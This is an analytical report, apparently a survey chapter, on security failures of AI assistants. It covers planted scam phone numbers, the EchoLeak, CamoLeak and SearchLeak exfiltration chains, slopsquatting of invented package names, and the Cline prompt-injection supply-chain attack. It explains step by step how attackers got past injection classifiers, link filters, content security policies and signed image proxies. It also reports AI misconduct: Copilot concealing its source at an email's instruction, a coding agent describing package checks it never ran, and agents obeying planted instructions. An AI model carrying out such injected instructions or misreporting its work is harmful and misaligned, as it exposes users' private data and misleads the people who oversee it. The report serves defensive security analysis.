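None of this directly measures the phone-number fraud. The researchers couldn't run the full attack on commercial products without putting false text on the live web, but they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research, Google's version, pointed to pages the public can edit, so it is at least exposed to such an attack. Sol Azteca, the made-up restaurant, has no official website to contradict the planted text, so it is a better model for Swiggy Instamart than for Emirates. I Love SEO, a marketing blog,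 gives a second-hand account of a similar test with an invented brand. The model had no other information about the brand, so it treated the planted articles it retrieved as true.

The marketing agency Seer Interactive put 178 questions about brands to seven models. Its *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* counts a number as incorrect if it doesn't match the brand's own page. The share of scam numbers is presumably much smaller than 36%, since a mismatch could also be an old number or another department's line. Models can also give out wrong numbers with no scammer involved. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a Spanish engineer whose personal number the two chatbots had listed for pharmacies and other businesses, for reasons nobody has established. He received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months as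 a result.

### How the companies responded

In 2025, Google told the Post that its AI Overviews and search results were effective for common searches, that it had "taken action" on several of the examples, and that it was working on rarer queries. OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had relied on appeared to be gone, and that its answers could take time to update. Removing pages may not be enough, since Globes reports that thousands of new posts appear every day and that archived copies keep supplying the false numbers after a site deletes the original.

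When the Israeli researchers reported their findings in 2026, Google classified misleading AI answers as out of scope for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The exclusion is narrower than the denial of liability in the Globes headline, since Google could still work on the problem as spam, but it gives security researchers less reason to look for such cases. Most of the impersonated companies that the researchers contacted replied that the problem was not theirs to solve because nobody had breached their systems.

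OpenAI closed its report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. They do vary, and Gizmodo also failed to reproduce a false number after Aurascape's report. But a fraud doesn't need to work every time. If one answer in fifty contained the scammer's number, most people checking it would see nothing wrong, yet a popular search tool would still send the scammer plenty of callers. A better test is to ask the question many times and report the rate, as Zhang and colleagues did.

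### Reputation as a defense

One precaution is to give more weight to reputable sources. This hinders a scammer who can only publish on a new domain, but it can help one who gets a false number onto a respected site.

Suppose a tool scores each page by multiplying how well it matches the question by its domain's reputation, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A travel blogger's page with the genuine number scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A scammer's page that matches equally well but sits on a new domain scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so it ranks below the blogger's. If the scammer puts the same page on a hacked university server with a reputation of 0.9, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, three times the blogger's score. Without the reputation weighting, all three pages would tie. Real rankings are far more complicated, but any system that scores whole domains has this weakness.

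The tool could instead check whether the source is in a position to know the answer. A university's domain is good evidence about its courses but almost none about an airline's phone number, for which the natural authority is the airline's own site. This check is harder to apply to questions with no official source, such as where to eat in Austin, for which the user wants the public's opinions. Zhang and colleagues found that excluding all publicly editable pages stopped their attack but made the reports worse. Simple detectors that looked for anomalies in the retrieved text or the finished report did not reliably catch the planted material.

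### Agreement between sources

Requiring several sources to agree is a good defense against honest mistakes. Two people who each get a phone number wrong will rarely give the same wrong number, so a number that appears on several independent pages is very likely right. This reasoning fails if one person wrote all the pages. The 154 pages CYJAX reported covered 14 airlines, an average of 11 per airline, and all had a similar structure. Counting each airline's pages as independent sources would make a false number look well established.

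Requiring the pages to be on different domains would help only a little, since scammers already post the same number on university sites, YouTube and Yelp. If an honest directory copies a planted number, a source unconnected to the scammer also appears to confirm it, and an archived copy can look like another source. Deep-research agents have a related problem when ten searches all lead to the same Reddit thread, which is only one source.

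Users who try to confirm a number may not discover that it is false. According to Morris, in *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers*, Google advises people to confirm numbers with another search, but that search may return the same planted pages. Asking a chatbot can also fail. Willison (2024) recounts that when someone asked Meta's chatbot whether a scammer's number was a Facebook helpline, the chatbot said it was.

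A search tool could treat a phone number as suspicious if it is listed as the official line of several unrelated companies. Rivlin's number appeared as the helpline of several competing cruise lines, and Aurascape found one number for both Emirates and British Airways. Some travel agencies serve many airlines, but their numbers shouldn't be listed as any airline's own. Scammers could respond by using a separate number for each brand, at some extra cost.

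Disagreement among the phone numbers found online is more informative here than agreement. When Gizmodo asked Perplexity for the Emirates number, it declined to give one because the numbers online conflicted, and referred the reporter to the airline's website. A scammer could cause such refusals by planting more numbers, but the user would lose only a little time.

### Citations and vetted business data

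A citation can accurately point to a page containing the number and still mislead, because a page on a hacked university site looks trustworthy. Trusting only the company's own pages would have ruled out most of the sources cited in Seer Interactive's test, 59% of which were third parties. A citation to a contaminated page also doesn't reliably show that an answer is wrong, since Aurascape found correct airline numbers in answers that drew on such pages. It might help if the answer described the source, for instance as a PDF on a university's server, so that readers could see the mismatch between the source and the company without clicking.

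Blumenthal and Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, want Google to take business numbers only from its databases of vetted information. Ray would also prefer that AI Overviews not appear for such searches. Using only vetted databases seems the best remedy for phone numbers, because scammers could not write to the source, but it depends on keeping the vetted data separate from what the public adds. Williams (2026), in *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?*, reports that scammers have been adding AI-generated images with fake phone numbers to business listings, so a model that read the images as well as the phone field would again be exposed to fake numbers. The database would also need to record when a company has no phone line, or a search for Swiggy Instamart's number would fall back on the open web.

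## EchoLeak: company data leaving Microsoft 365 Copilot through an approved domain

In 2025 the startup Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal company files through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email. Copilot is the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Aim named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. The phone scammers only needed a model to repeat false information, but an attacker stealing files has to get the model to follow instructions and then get the files out.

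Copilot answers a question by first retrieving related material from the employer's Microsoft systems. Copilot's sources include the user's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to a report by Aim's research team (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Only employees can query Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and that email becomes part of the material Copilot searches. A stranger's email and the company's private files can therefore end up together in the model's input.

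### How the email passed each safeguard

The first safeguard was a classifier that screens text for prompt injection. The researchers got past it by wording their instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Such text is hard to classify because ordinary business email is full of instructions. Microsoft (2025) describes its own injection classifier as a probabilistic defense, which makes an attack less likely, rather than a deterministic one, which rules a particular attack out.

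Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. Many retrieval systems represent each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with many sections, each presented as a complete guide to a topic such as employee onboarding or leave of absence. They repeated the instructions in every section. If the system splits the email into pieces, each piece can match different questions. This made Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia does not say how often it worked.

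Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though the victim did have to ask Copilot something. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning email in the background. But in both Ravia's account and *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), an ordinary question leads Copilot to retrieve the email.

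The email told the model to put the most sensitive information from its input into a web address. Ravia compares the model to a program that runs with higher privileges than the person who starts it, which makes it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. Copilot had the same access as the user, who was entitled to read all of this material. Those permissions determined what the user could see, but they did not reflect that a stranger had written some of the instructions.

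OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address a visitor requests and often logs it, so a web address can carry stolen text. To prevent this, Copilot had a filter that was supposed to remove links to outside sites from its answers. The answers use Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which allows several ways of writing a link. The filter was meant to be strict and recognized the usual form, but an ordinary bug made it miss a variant that puts the address on a separate line.

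The attack still needed the user to click the link. The researchers replaced the link with an image, written in the same overlooked notation, because browsers fetch images automatically. The next obstacle was the content security policy, which a website uses to tell the browser which domains its pages may load content from. For images, the policy on Copilot's page listed 29 distinct entries, mostly Microsoft services, and 11 of them covered every subdomain. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser would not contact it.

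The researchers looked for an approved service that would contact the attacker's server for them. SharePoint could do this, but only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service that fetches content from other websites didn't require this. The model wrote an image address that pointed to Teams and contained both the attacker's address and the stolen text. The browser sent the request because Teams was on the approved list, and Teams passed the text on to the attacker's server. The policy correctly restricted which servers the browser contacted, but it couldn't control what those servers did next.

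Copilot can also cite its sources, which might have led the user to the email. The email told its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and the model did not mention it.

### Disclosure and repair

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Goldman, Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May, and the process took five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's technical chief, thought this was very long and attributed it partly to the time needed to find and brief the right teams. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

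Microsoft's June 11 advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as fully mitigated but does not explain how. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from content that arrives from outside. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). The scores differ partly because only Microsoft assumed the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component.

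There is no evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. Aim knew of no affected customers, Microsoft said there were none, and CISA, the US cyber security agency, listed no exploitation three days after the advisory. A lack of complaints is weak evidence, since a victim would have noticed at most a broken image. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, but the company did not explain how it had checked. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is accurate only in that the researchers' attack worked on a real product.

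### CamoLeak and the signed image proxy

GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, had a similar flaw. In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Willison describes a leak in the version for the VS Code editor. GitHub fixed that leak in 2024 by blocking images from untrusted domains. In a later leak, CamoLeak, data left through a domain that GitHub runs.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* is a first-hand account of a flaw that a researcher found in GitHub Copilot Chat in June 2025. The researcher used GitHub's feature for invisible comments to hide instructions in the description of a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). When another user asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request, the model followed the hidden instructions with that user's access to private code.

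GitHub's content security policy blocks images from outside domains, so those images have to pass through a GitHub service called Camo. When someone posts an image, GitHub replaces its address with a Camo address that includes a cryptographic signature, and Camo fetches only images with valid signatures. This safeguard is much stronger than the one in EchoLeak, where the Teams service would fetch an address that the model had just composed, because the model cannot produce a valid Camo signature for a new address containing stolen text.

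The researcher got around this by preparing an image for every letter and symbol, each with an address that GitHub had signed in advance. The hidden comment contained all the addresses and an instruction for the model to write out the private text as a row of these images, each a single transparent pixel. As the browser loaded them, the researcher's server received one request per character. None of the addresses contained private data, but the order of the requests spelled out the text.

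A choice among *n* prepared addresses can carry up to log₂ *n* bits. With 64 images, each request carries 6 bits, so a 40-character password drawn from 64 possible characters takes 40 requests. With two images, it would take 240. Approving fewer addresses therefore slows the leak but does not stop it, as long as the model can choose which ones to request and in what order.

The researcher demonstrated the attack by extracting the description of an unpatched vulnerability from a private project and having Copilot search a victim's code for cloud access keys. GitHub said it had fixed the problem by August 14, 2025. It turned off all images in Copilot Chat, which removed this channel instead of filtering it. Public disclosure followed on October 8. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies the case as an incident that harmed users, but its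 explanation refers to "potential harm" and gives no example of theft outside the research.

A similar trick worked on Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Willison reports that Claude's tool for opening web pages would not visit an address Claude had made up, but would follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to find the user's profile by navigating letter by letter. This gave Paul the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

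### SearchLeak, a year after EchoLeak

In June 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot turned out to have another leak through an approved domain. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a link to Copilot's search page. The page's web address can include a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. The victim had to click the link, which makes SearchLeak less dangerous than EchoLeak, but the link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to block it.

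The instructions had Copilot find an email and put its title into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard made the browser display such output as plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it requested the image before the safeguard applied. The request went to Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address a user supplies. Bing then contacted the attacker's server with the title in the address. Email titles can be valuable because they often contain login codes.

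The approved list published in Aim's 2025 report already included Bing's domain. A month after that report, Microsoft wrote that when someone reports a flaw, it also looks for variants and tries to protect against the general class. The Bing route is a close variant of the Teams route, so Microsoft's search appears to have been incomplete. But a thorough check of the list would require examining every feature of every service on it, and repeating the work whenever a service changed.

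Microsoft rates the SearchLeak flaw critical, with a score of 6.5, in its advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the flaw and that nobody had exploited it.

### What approval of a domain establishes

Putting a domain on an approved list usually means that someone trusts the company that runs it, which is a reasonable basis for letting a page load pictures from it. But loading a picture also sends data to the server, and someone other than the company that runs the server may end up with that data. The assurance gap is that a domain approved only as a source of pictures is treated as approved to receive data too.

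An attacker may be able to receive data through an approved domain by having an account with the company that runs it. Willison describes a flaw in Superhuman, an email assistant whose policy allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms is on that domain, and a form can record data sent in a web address. Researchers used this to send the contents of dozens of emails to a form they controlled. The Google address doesn't show who will read the responses. Anthropic's Claude Cowork had the same weakness. It could contact only listed domains, but one of these was Anthropic's developer API. Researchers had the agent upload a user's files there with an attacker's access key, so the attacker could collect them.

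An approved domain can change owners. In a case known as ForcedLeak, Salesforce's Agentforce still approved a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data from the agent. According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce recovered the domain and began checking the links its agents produce against a list of trusted addresses. This fixes the flaw, but it still depends on someone keeping a list accurate.

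Approved sites may also forward visitors elsewhere. The security company Tenable found that ChatGPT's check for unsafe links always accepted bing.com, although Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to other websites.

Varonis advises companies to treat any approved domain that fetches web addresses supplied by users as a possible leak. This rule would have flagged Teams and Bing, but not Google Forms or Anthropic's developer interface, so reviewers should also check whether strangers can open accounts on the domain. Approving individual files instead of whole domains would block most of these routes, but not CamoLeak's, because the attacker's images were approved one by one.

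### Private data, untrusted text and an outgoing channel

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. An assistant with only two of these abilities may still give bad answers, but a stranger can't use it to steal data in this way. Willison argues that removing one of them is the only reliable defense, since attackers will look for whatever a filter misses.

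Access to private data is the hardest thing to remove from an office assistant, since that access is the reason for having one. Companies can still use Microsoft's labels and policies to keep selected files out of Copilot's summaries, which reduces how much data could leak.

Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer from internal sources by default, use outside material only when the user explicitly asks for it, and never mix the two. This would have stopped EchoLeak at the retrieval stage, but it would also make Copilot less useful for questions that need both, such as whether a supplier's email agrees with the contract on file. It would not have stopped SearchLeak, where the instructions arrived as the user's own query. Information-flow systems, such as Microsoft's FIDES, try to allow some mixing by tracking where data came from.

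Willison thinks the outgoing channel is usually the easiest to remove. GitHub's decision to turn off images supports this, since programmers can do without pictures in a chat about code. Milder restrictions are less certain to work. Reddy and Gujral's table of defenses marks a signed image proxy as sufficient to block automatic leaks of this kind. The table refers to "our tests", but they state elsewhere in the paper that they ran no experiments, so the table's ratings are judgments. A month later, the CamoLeak report showed an attack that worked through a signed proxy. Reddy and Gujral's version adds an expiry time to each signature, which would force an attacker to prepare the images shortly before use but would not stop the model from choosing their order.

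Agents with more tools have more ways to send data out, and some are easy to overlook. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, presumably because a message to oneself seems safe. Willison reported in May 2026 that such a message could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened it, the requests for those images could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

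## Software package names invented by models and registered by attackers

Coding models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and whoever registers such a name first decides what people get when they install it. These names are even easier to take over than the lapsed domain in ForcedLeak, because nobody has ever owned them.

A package is a bundle of code that other programs can reuse. Python programmers usually get packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm, by running a command that includes the package's name. Anyone with an email address can publish to either registry, and neither reviews first uploads, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.

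An attacker can ask a model programming questions, note which recommended packages are missing from the registry, and publish malware under one of those names. When a developer later asks a similar question, the model may recommend the same name. If the developer, or an agent working for the developer, installs the package, it delivers the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspellings of popular package names.

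The registry works as intended throughout, delivering whatever package is registered under the requested name. It doesn't guarantee that the package is safe or that it is the one the model described. Until someone registers the name, the install command fails with an error, so the developer can see that something is wrong. After the attacker registers it, the command succeeds, and the developer is likely to take this as confirmation that the recommendation was good.

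### How often models invent names

The best-known measurements are from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!* They had 16 models produce 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. Only about 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code or the task required. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% were missing from the Python and JavaScript registries' January 2024 lists. The missing share averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

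In April 2026 Churilov put the same questions to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek's open model was in line with the others, so the large gap between open and proprietary models in 2024 has closed among leading models. But none did better than GPT-4 Turbo, which had the lowest rate in 2024, at 3.59%. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took names only from install commands and code and did not ask the models for lists of packages.

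Small models still often invent package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop. Retrieving relevant information before the model answered reduced the rate to 11.5%. Churilov tested models without retrieval, so a coding agent that looks up packages may invent fewer names than his figures suggest.

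### Why repetition matters more than the overall rate

An attacker has to register particular names. The expected number of installations from one name is roughly

*N* × *p* × *q*,

where *N* is the number of relevant questions people ask, *p* is the chance that the model answers with exactly that name, and *q* is the chance that the person or agent then installs it. The overall rate of invention says little about *p*. Suppose a model invents a package in 5% of 100,000 answers. If all 5,000 names are different, registering one of them reaches a single potential victim. If 500 of the answers contain the same name, one registration reaches 500.

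Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name reappeared all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never reappeared for 39%. An attacker can therefore repeat a question a few times and register only the names that recur. Making the models' output less random did not stop them from inventing names, since an invented name is often the model's most likely answer.

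Developers rarely type identical prompts, so it also matters whether different questions and models produce the same invented names. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but, by his counts, accounted for 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five models.

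Attackers cannot register some of the invented names. PyPI prohibits certain names, and npm lets an organization reserve every name that begins with its prefix. When Churilov sent an earlier, longer version of the list to the registry's staff and a security company, they judged that outsiders could register 41 of the PyPI names and 12 of the npm names.

### How an invented name spreads

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a command-line tool called huggingface-cli. The tool comes in a package with a different name, but models kept telling people to install a package called "huggingface-cli", which did not exist. In December 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name. His report, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, says it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. He also uploaded a package with a nonsense name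 to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners, but doesn't say how many downloads that package received. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* puts the downloads of "huggingface-cli" at more than 15,000 and says it is unclear whether AI suggestions caused them. People could easily have guessed the package name, since it is what the tool is called.

The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reports that by February 2024 the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a project from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, told users to install Lanyado's package. People could then get the wrong package without consulting a model, and they had reason to trust it because the instructions came from a large company.

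Agent skills can spread a name more directly. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered "react-codeshift" on npm after finding it in public code. The name blends two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name to a single change in October 2025 that added 47 model-written skills to a collection on GitHub, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills told agents to download and run the nonexistent package.

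By the time Eriksen registered the name, 237 repositories contained it. About 100 were direct copies of the original collection, one user had put the name in more than 30 projects, and someone had translated the skill into Japanese. As with the planted phone numbers, many copies of one mistake could look like independent confirmation. Every agent that loads the skill also gets the same name, no matter how rarely a model would invent it again.

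After a burst of downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to scanners and registry mirrors, the package received one to four downloads a day. Eriksen thinks these came from agents following the skills, which is plausible, though download counts don't show who ran the command. The package was an empty placeholder, and nobody was harmed. The spread was accidental, but *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) considers attackers who write innocent-looking skills that make agents invent package names more often.

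### Demonstrations and malicious use

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that the method also works for code repositories and skills. When a user asks a coding assistant to copy a GitHub project by name, the model may have to guess which account owns it. The researchers planted instructions for agents at addresses that models wrongly guessed. Coding assistants such as Cursor and Windsurf carried out the planted instructions in 20% to 65% of attempts. OpenClaw and similar assistants, which the researchers asked to install skills, did so in 40% to 100% of attempts. Each result rests on only 10 or 20 attempts, and the researchers looked for names that models often got wrong, so ordinary users would encounter the problem less often.

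There is much less evidence of criminals doing this. In November 2026 Churilov checked the 2,282 invented names and found that outsiders had registered 25 of them (1.1%) over about six months. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. He did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The list of names shared by all five models had been public by mistake during this period, yet outsiders registered those names no more often than the rest. The study could have detected only a large increase, but attackers evidently did not rush to use the list.

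Churilov also found that the models recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the tests. The registries had removed the malware, but the names are still dangerous if anyone can register them again. This doesn't show that the original attackers got the names from a model.

The same doubt applies to individual cases. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, describes the malicious npm package unused-imports, which was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Its name is a shortened form of the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports, and a person could have shortened it as easily as a model. Durnas thinks slopsquatting is already happening but concedes that Aikido can't prove what attackers intend with the names they choose.

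In August 2026 an attacker flooded npm with malicious packages, but the evidence that models invented the package names is weak. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) counts 789 packages. The headline of OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* attributes the attack to slopsquatting, but its text says only that the names appear to be either AI-invented or random. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes names built by automatically combining words, which an attacker can do without a coding model.

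### Phantom squatting

In mid-2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported a similar problem with web domains, which it called phantom squatting. The team gave two small commercial models 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million web addresses. It then watched to see whether anyone registered the domains that did not yet exist. On March 8, 2026, for example, the models produced addresses on an unregistered domain resembling a postal service's online marketplace. An attacker registered the domain on March 31 and used it for phishing. In the other cases where the models produced a domain before it was registered, the registration came 35 to 51 days later.

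Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively exploiting invented domains, but its cases don't show that attackers took the names from models. They do show that models can predict some phishing domains, which is useful to defenders. A brand followed by "login" or "business" is an obvious choice for a fraudster, and in one case the attacker registered the domain 11 months before the models produced it. The attacker in the March case used an AI coding assistant to build the phishing site, but Unit 42 presents no record of the assistant suggesting the domain, or of any victim arriving through an AI answer. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026) nevertheless says that exploiting invented domains has resulted in stolen credentials. A better test would compare how often attackers register invented domains with how often they register equally plausible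 ones that the models did not produce.

Unit 42's estimate of 250,000 unregistered domains is also hard to reconcile with its breakdown of the nonexistent addresses. Unit 42 says only about 87,600 of them have an invented domain, and the rest are invented pages or subdomains on existing domains.

### Defenses

Checking that a package exists before installing it mostly rejects names whose installation would have failed anyway. Once an attacker registers an invented name, the package exists and passes the check. Spracklen and colleagues reject such filters for this reason. The check is still worth running on skills and documentation before publication, and would have caught react-codeshift in October 2025. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking names while the model is writing them, which can prevent errors earlier but depends just as much on which packages are on the list they are checked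 against.

Checking names against an older package list would still catch a name that an attacker registered yesterday, but it would also reject legitimate new packages. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used lists from 2025 and wrongly counted between 45 and 77 mentions per model as inventions, even though the packages already existed when the models named them.

A minimum package age works like a list of packages that is always, say, two weeks old. It gives scanners time to find malware, and would probably have stopped most installations from the August flood, which researchers noticed within days. It is weaker against an attacker who waits, since holding a name is free and the models keep recommending it. The rule should also apply to each new release, or an attacker could register an empty package and add malware once the package is old enough.

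Registries can refuse names that are too close to existing ones, as npm does. This catches misspellings, but only 13.4% of the invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues examined were within two characters of a real package. The rule might block a larger proportion of the names attackers want most, since 54 of the 104 names shared by Churilov's models were one character away from a registered package.

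A curated registry, which contains only approved packages, offers an organization the best protection. If a model invents a package name, installing it from the registry fails even after an attacker has registered the name publicly. The registry needs constant upkeep, and approval has to depend on more than popularity, because Lanyado's empty package would have looked popular after three months.

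Lock files record the exact version of each package a project uses, usually with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that later installations get identical files. They help against tampering with genuine packages, but if the first installation fetched the attacker's package, later installations that use the lock file will fetch it too.

Human reviewers have to check more than the name, which will usually seem plausible. Durnas recommends checking who published the package and when. The npm tool that runs packages directly asks for confirmation before downloading an unfamiliar one, but Eriksen expects most people and agents to agree without checking.

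Agents are poor substitutes for a reviewer. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that coding agents were far better at catching bad package names than bad sources, and installed from untrusted registries almost unconditionally. In one test, an agent installed a misspelled package and, when later asked if it had verified the package, described in full checks it had not run. Confirming that a check took place therefore requires a record from the software that ran it. Durnas suggests treating installation by an agent as a privileged operation. In practice, this could mean that the agent installs freely from a curated registry but needs a person's approval for anything else.

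## Tampered releases of Cline and LiteLLM

A developer who installs the right package can receive an attacker's code if the attacker can publish under that package's name. In 2026 this happened with two tools popular with AI developers. Cline is a coding assistant that runs in a programmer's editor or terminal. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call more than 100 models through one interface. The package registries accepted the tampered releases because the attackers uploaded them with the projects' own credentials.

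### How a project publishes a release

Many software projects now publish their packages automatically. They write a script, called a workflow, and a hosted service such as GitHub Actions or CircleCI runs it on a temporary computer when an event such as a code change, a new bug report or a scheduled time triggers it. One workflow may test the code or scan it for known vulnerabilities, while another builds the package and uploads it to npm or PyPI.

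To upload a package, the workflow needs a publishing token, a string of characters that the registry accepts in place of a password. Anyone who has the token can publish. A traditional token works until somebody revokes it, and projects usually store it as a secret that the build service provides to certain workflows.

Build services also offer caches to speed up runs. A workflow can save its downloaded dependencies under a name, and a later run can restore them instead of downloading them again. The later run may then execute files that it didn't download itself.

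### Cline's issue-reading agent

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue (a bug report or request on GitHub) and wrote a first response. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt, so a stranger could write a title that Claude might take as an instruction.

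The maintainers had limited the damage this could do directly. The workflow could read the project's code and write to its issues, but it couldn't change the code and had no publishing tokens. Someone who reviewed this workflow alone could reasonably have concluded that the only secret at risk was an Anthropic API key.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) described how an attacker could get from there to the publishing tokens. GitHub lets every workflow on a project's main branch read and write the same cache, even workflows that don't use caching. In Khan's chain, the attacker opens an issue whose title gets Claude to install a package that runs the attacker's code. The code can't overwrite existing cache entries, but it can fill the cache with junk. Once the cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries, and the code saves its own files under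 the deleted entries' names. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the workflow that publishes Cline's nightly test version restores those files, and the attacker's code runs with access to the publishing tokens. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared overfull caches only once a day, which made the attack much harder.

Cline's nightly workflow reused a cache entry only if the entry's name matched a fingerprint of the project's lock file. A match showed only that someone had saved the entry under the right name, but the workflow relied on it as if it showed that the entry contained the right files.

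The nightly tokens also had the same publishing rights as the tokens for the main product. The two stores that carry Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, so a token for the nightly extension could publish the main one too. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions.

This is largely a harmful combination. The cache and the token system worked as designed, and the agent's limited permissions would have contained it if the workflows had shared nothing. Cline now accepts that giving a model shell access while it reads strangers' text amounts to giving every GitHub user shell access. David C favors a rule that lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, which would have ruled out this design.

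### The unauthorized release of February 17

Khan demonstrated only the first step of the chain, in a copy of Cline's repository and with a personal API key. Claude ran the planted code in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. Khan had used the cache technique successfully on other projects.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, sent several reminders, and published it on February 9 after getting no substantive reply. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it used to check showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. On February 10 an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working Cline tokens for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the two extension stores. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every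 old token.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used the npm token to publish cline 2.3.0. The only change from the previous version was an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version at 11:23, about eight hours later. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites an estimate from the security company StepSecurity of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Cline calls the payload benign and says that OpenClaw poses no security risk. That description is generous, because users hadn't asked for the agent and the same script could have installed anything.

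Accounts differ on whether the attacker used the flaw that Khan had found. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that an unknown actor used it. Khan writes only that this presumably happened. Cline describes the flaw when explaining the incident but does not say how this token was stolen.

There is good circumstantial evidence that someone poisoned the cache. Between January 31 and February 3, several nightly runs, including one that published to npm, failed in a way characteristic of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had released publicly. The anonymous email was also right about the npm token. The evidence that the attack began with a prompt injection is weaker. None of these accounts identifies an issue whose title deceived Claude, and Khan says only that the triage workflow is the "most obvious path" to the cache. The AI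 Incident Database lists Claude among the "alleged" systems involved, which seems accurate. The case shows that the whole chain was feasible, and a prompt injection probably began the real attack, but that is not certain.

### From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM

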